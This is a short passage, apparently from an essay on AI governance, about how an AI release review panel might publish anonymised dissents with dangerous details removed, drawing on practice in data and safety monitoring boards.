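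Publishing a detailed dissent about biological weapons could help someone build one, and members may speak less freely if they expect newspapers to quote them. Calis and colleagues discourage data and safety monitoring boards (DSMBs) from voting and suggest that formal statements describe disagreements without naming who held each view. An AI panel could also publish its reasons without names and remove dangerous details, but leaving out members' fields as well would prevent readers from learning which expertise had mattered. Publishing a few months after release would also help, since members could speak freely during the review and still expect someone to check their reasoning afterwards.
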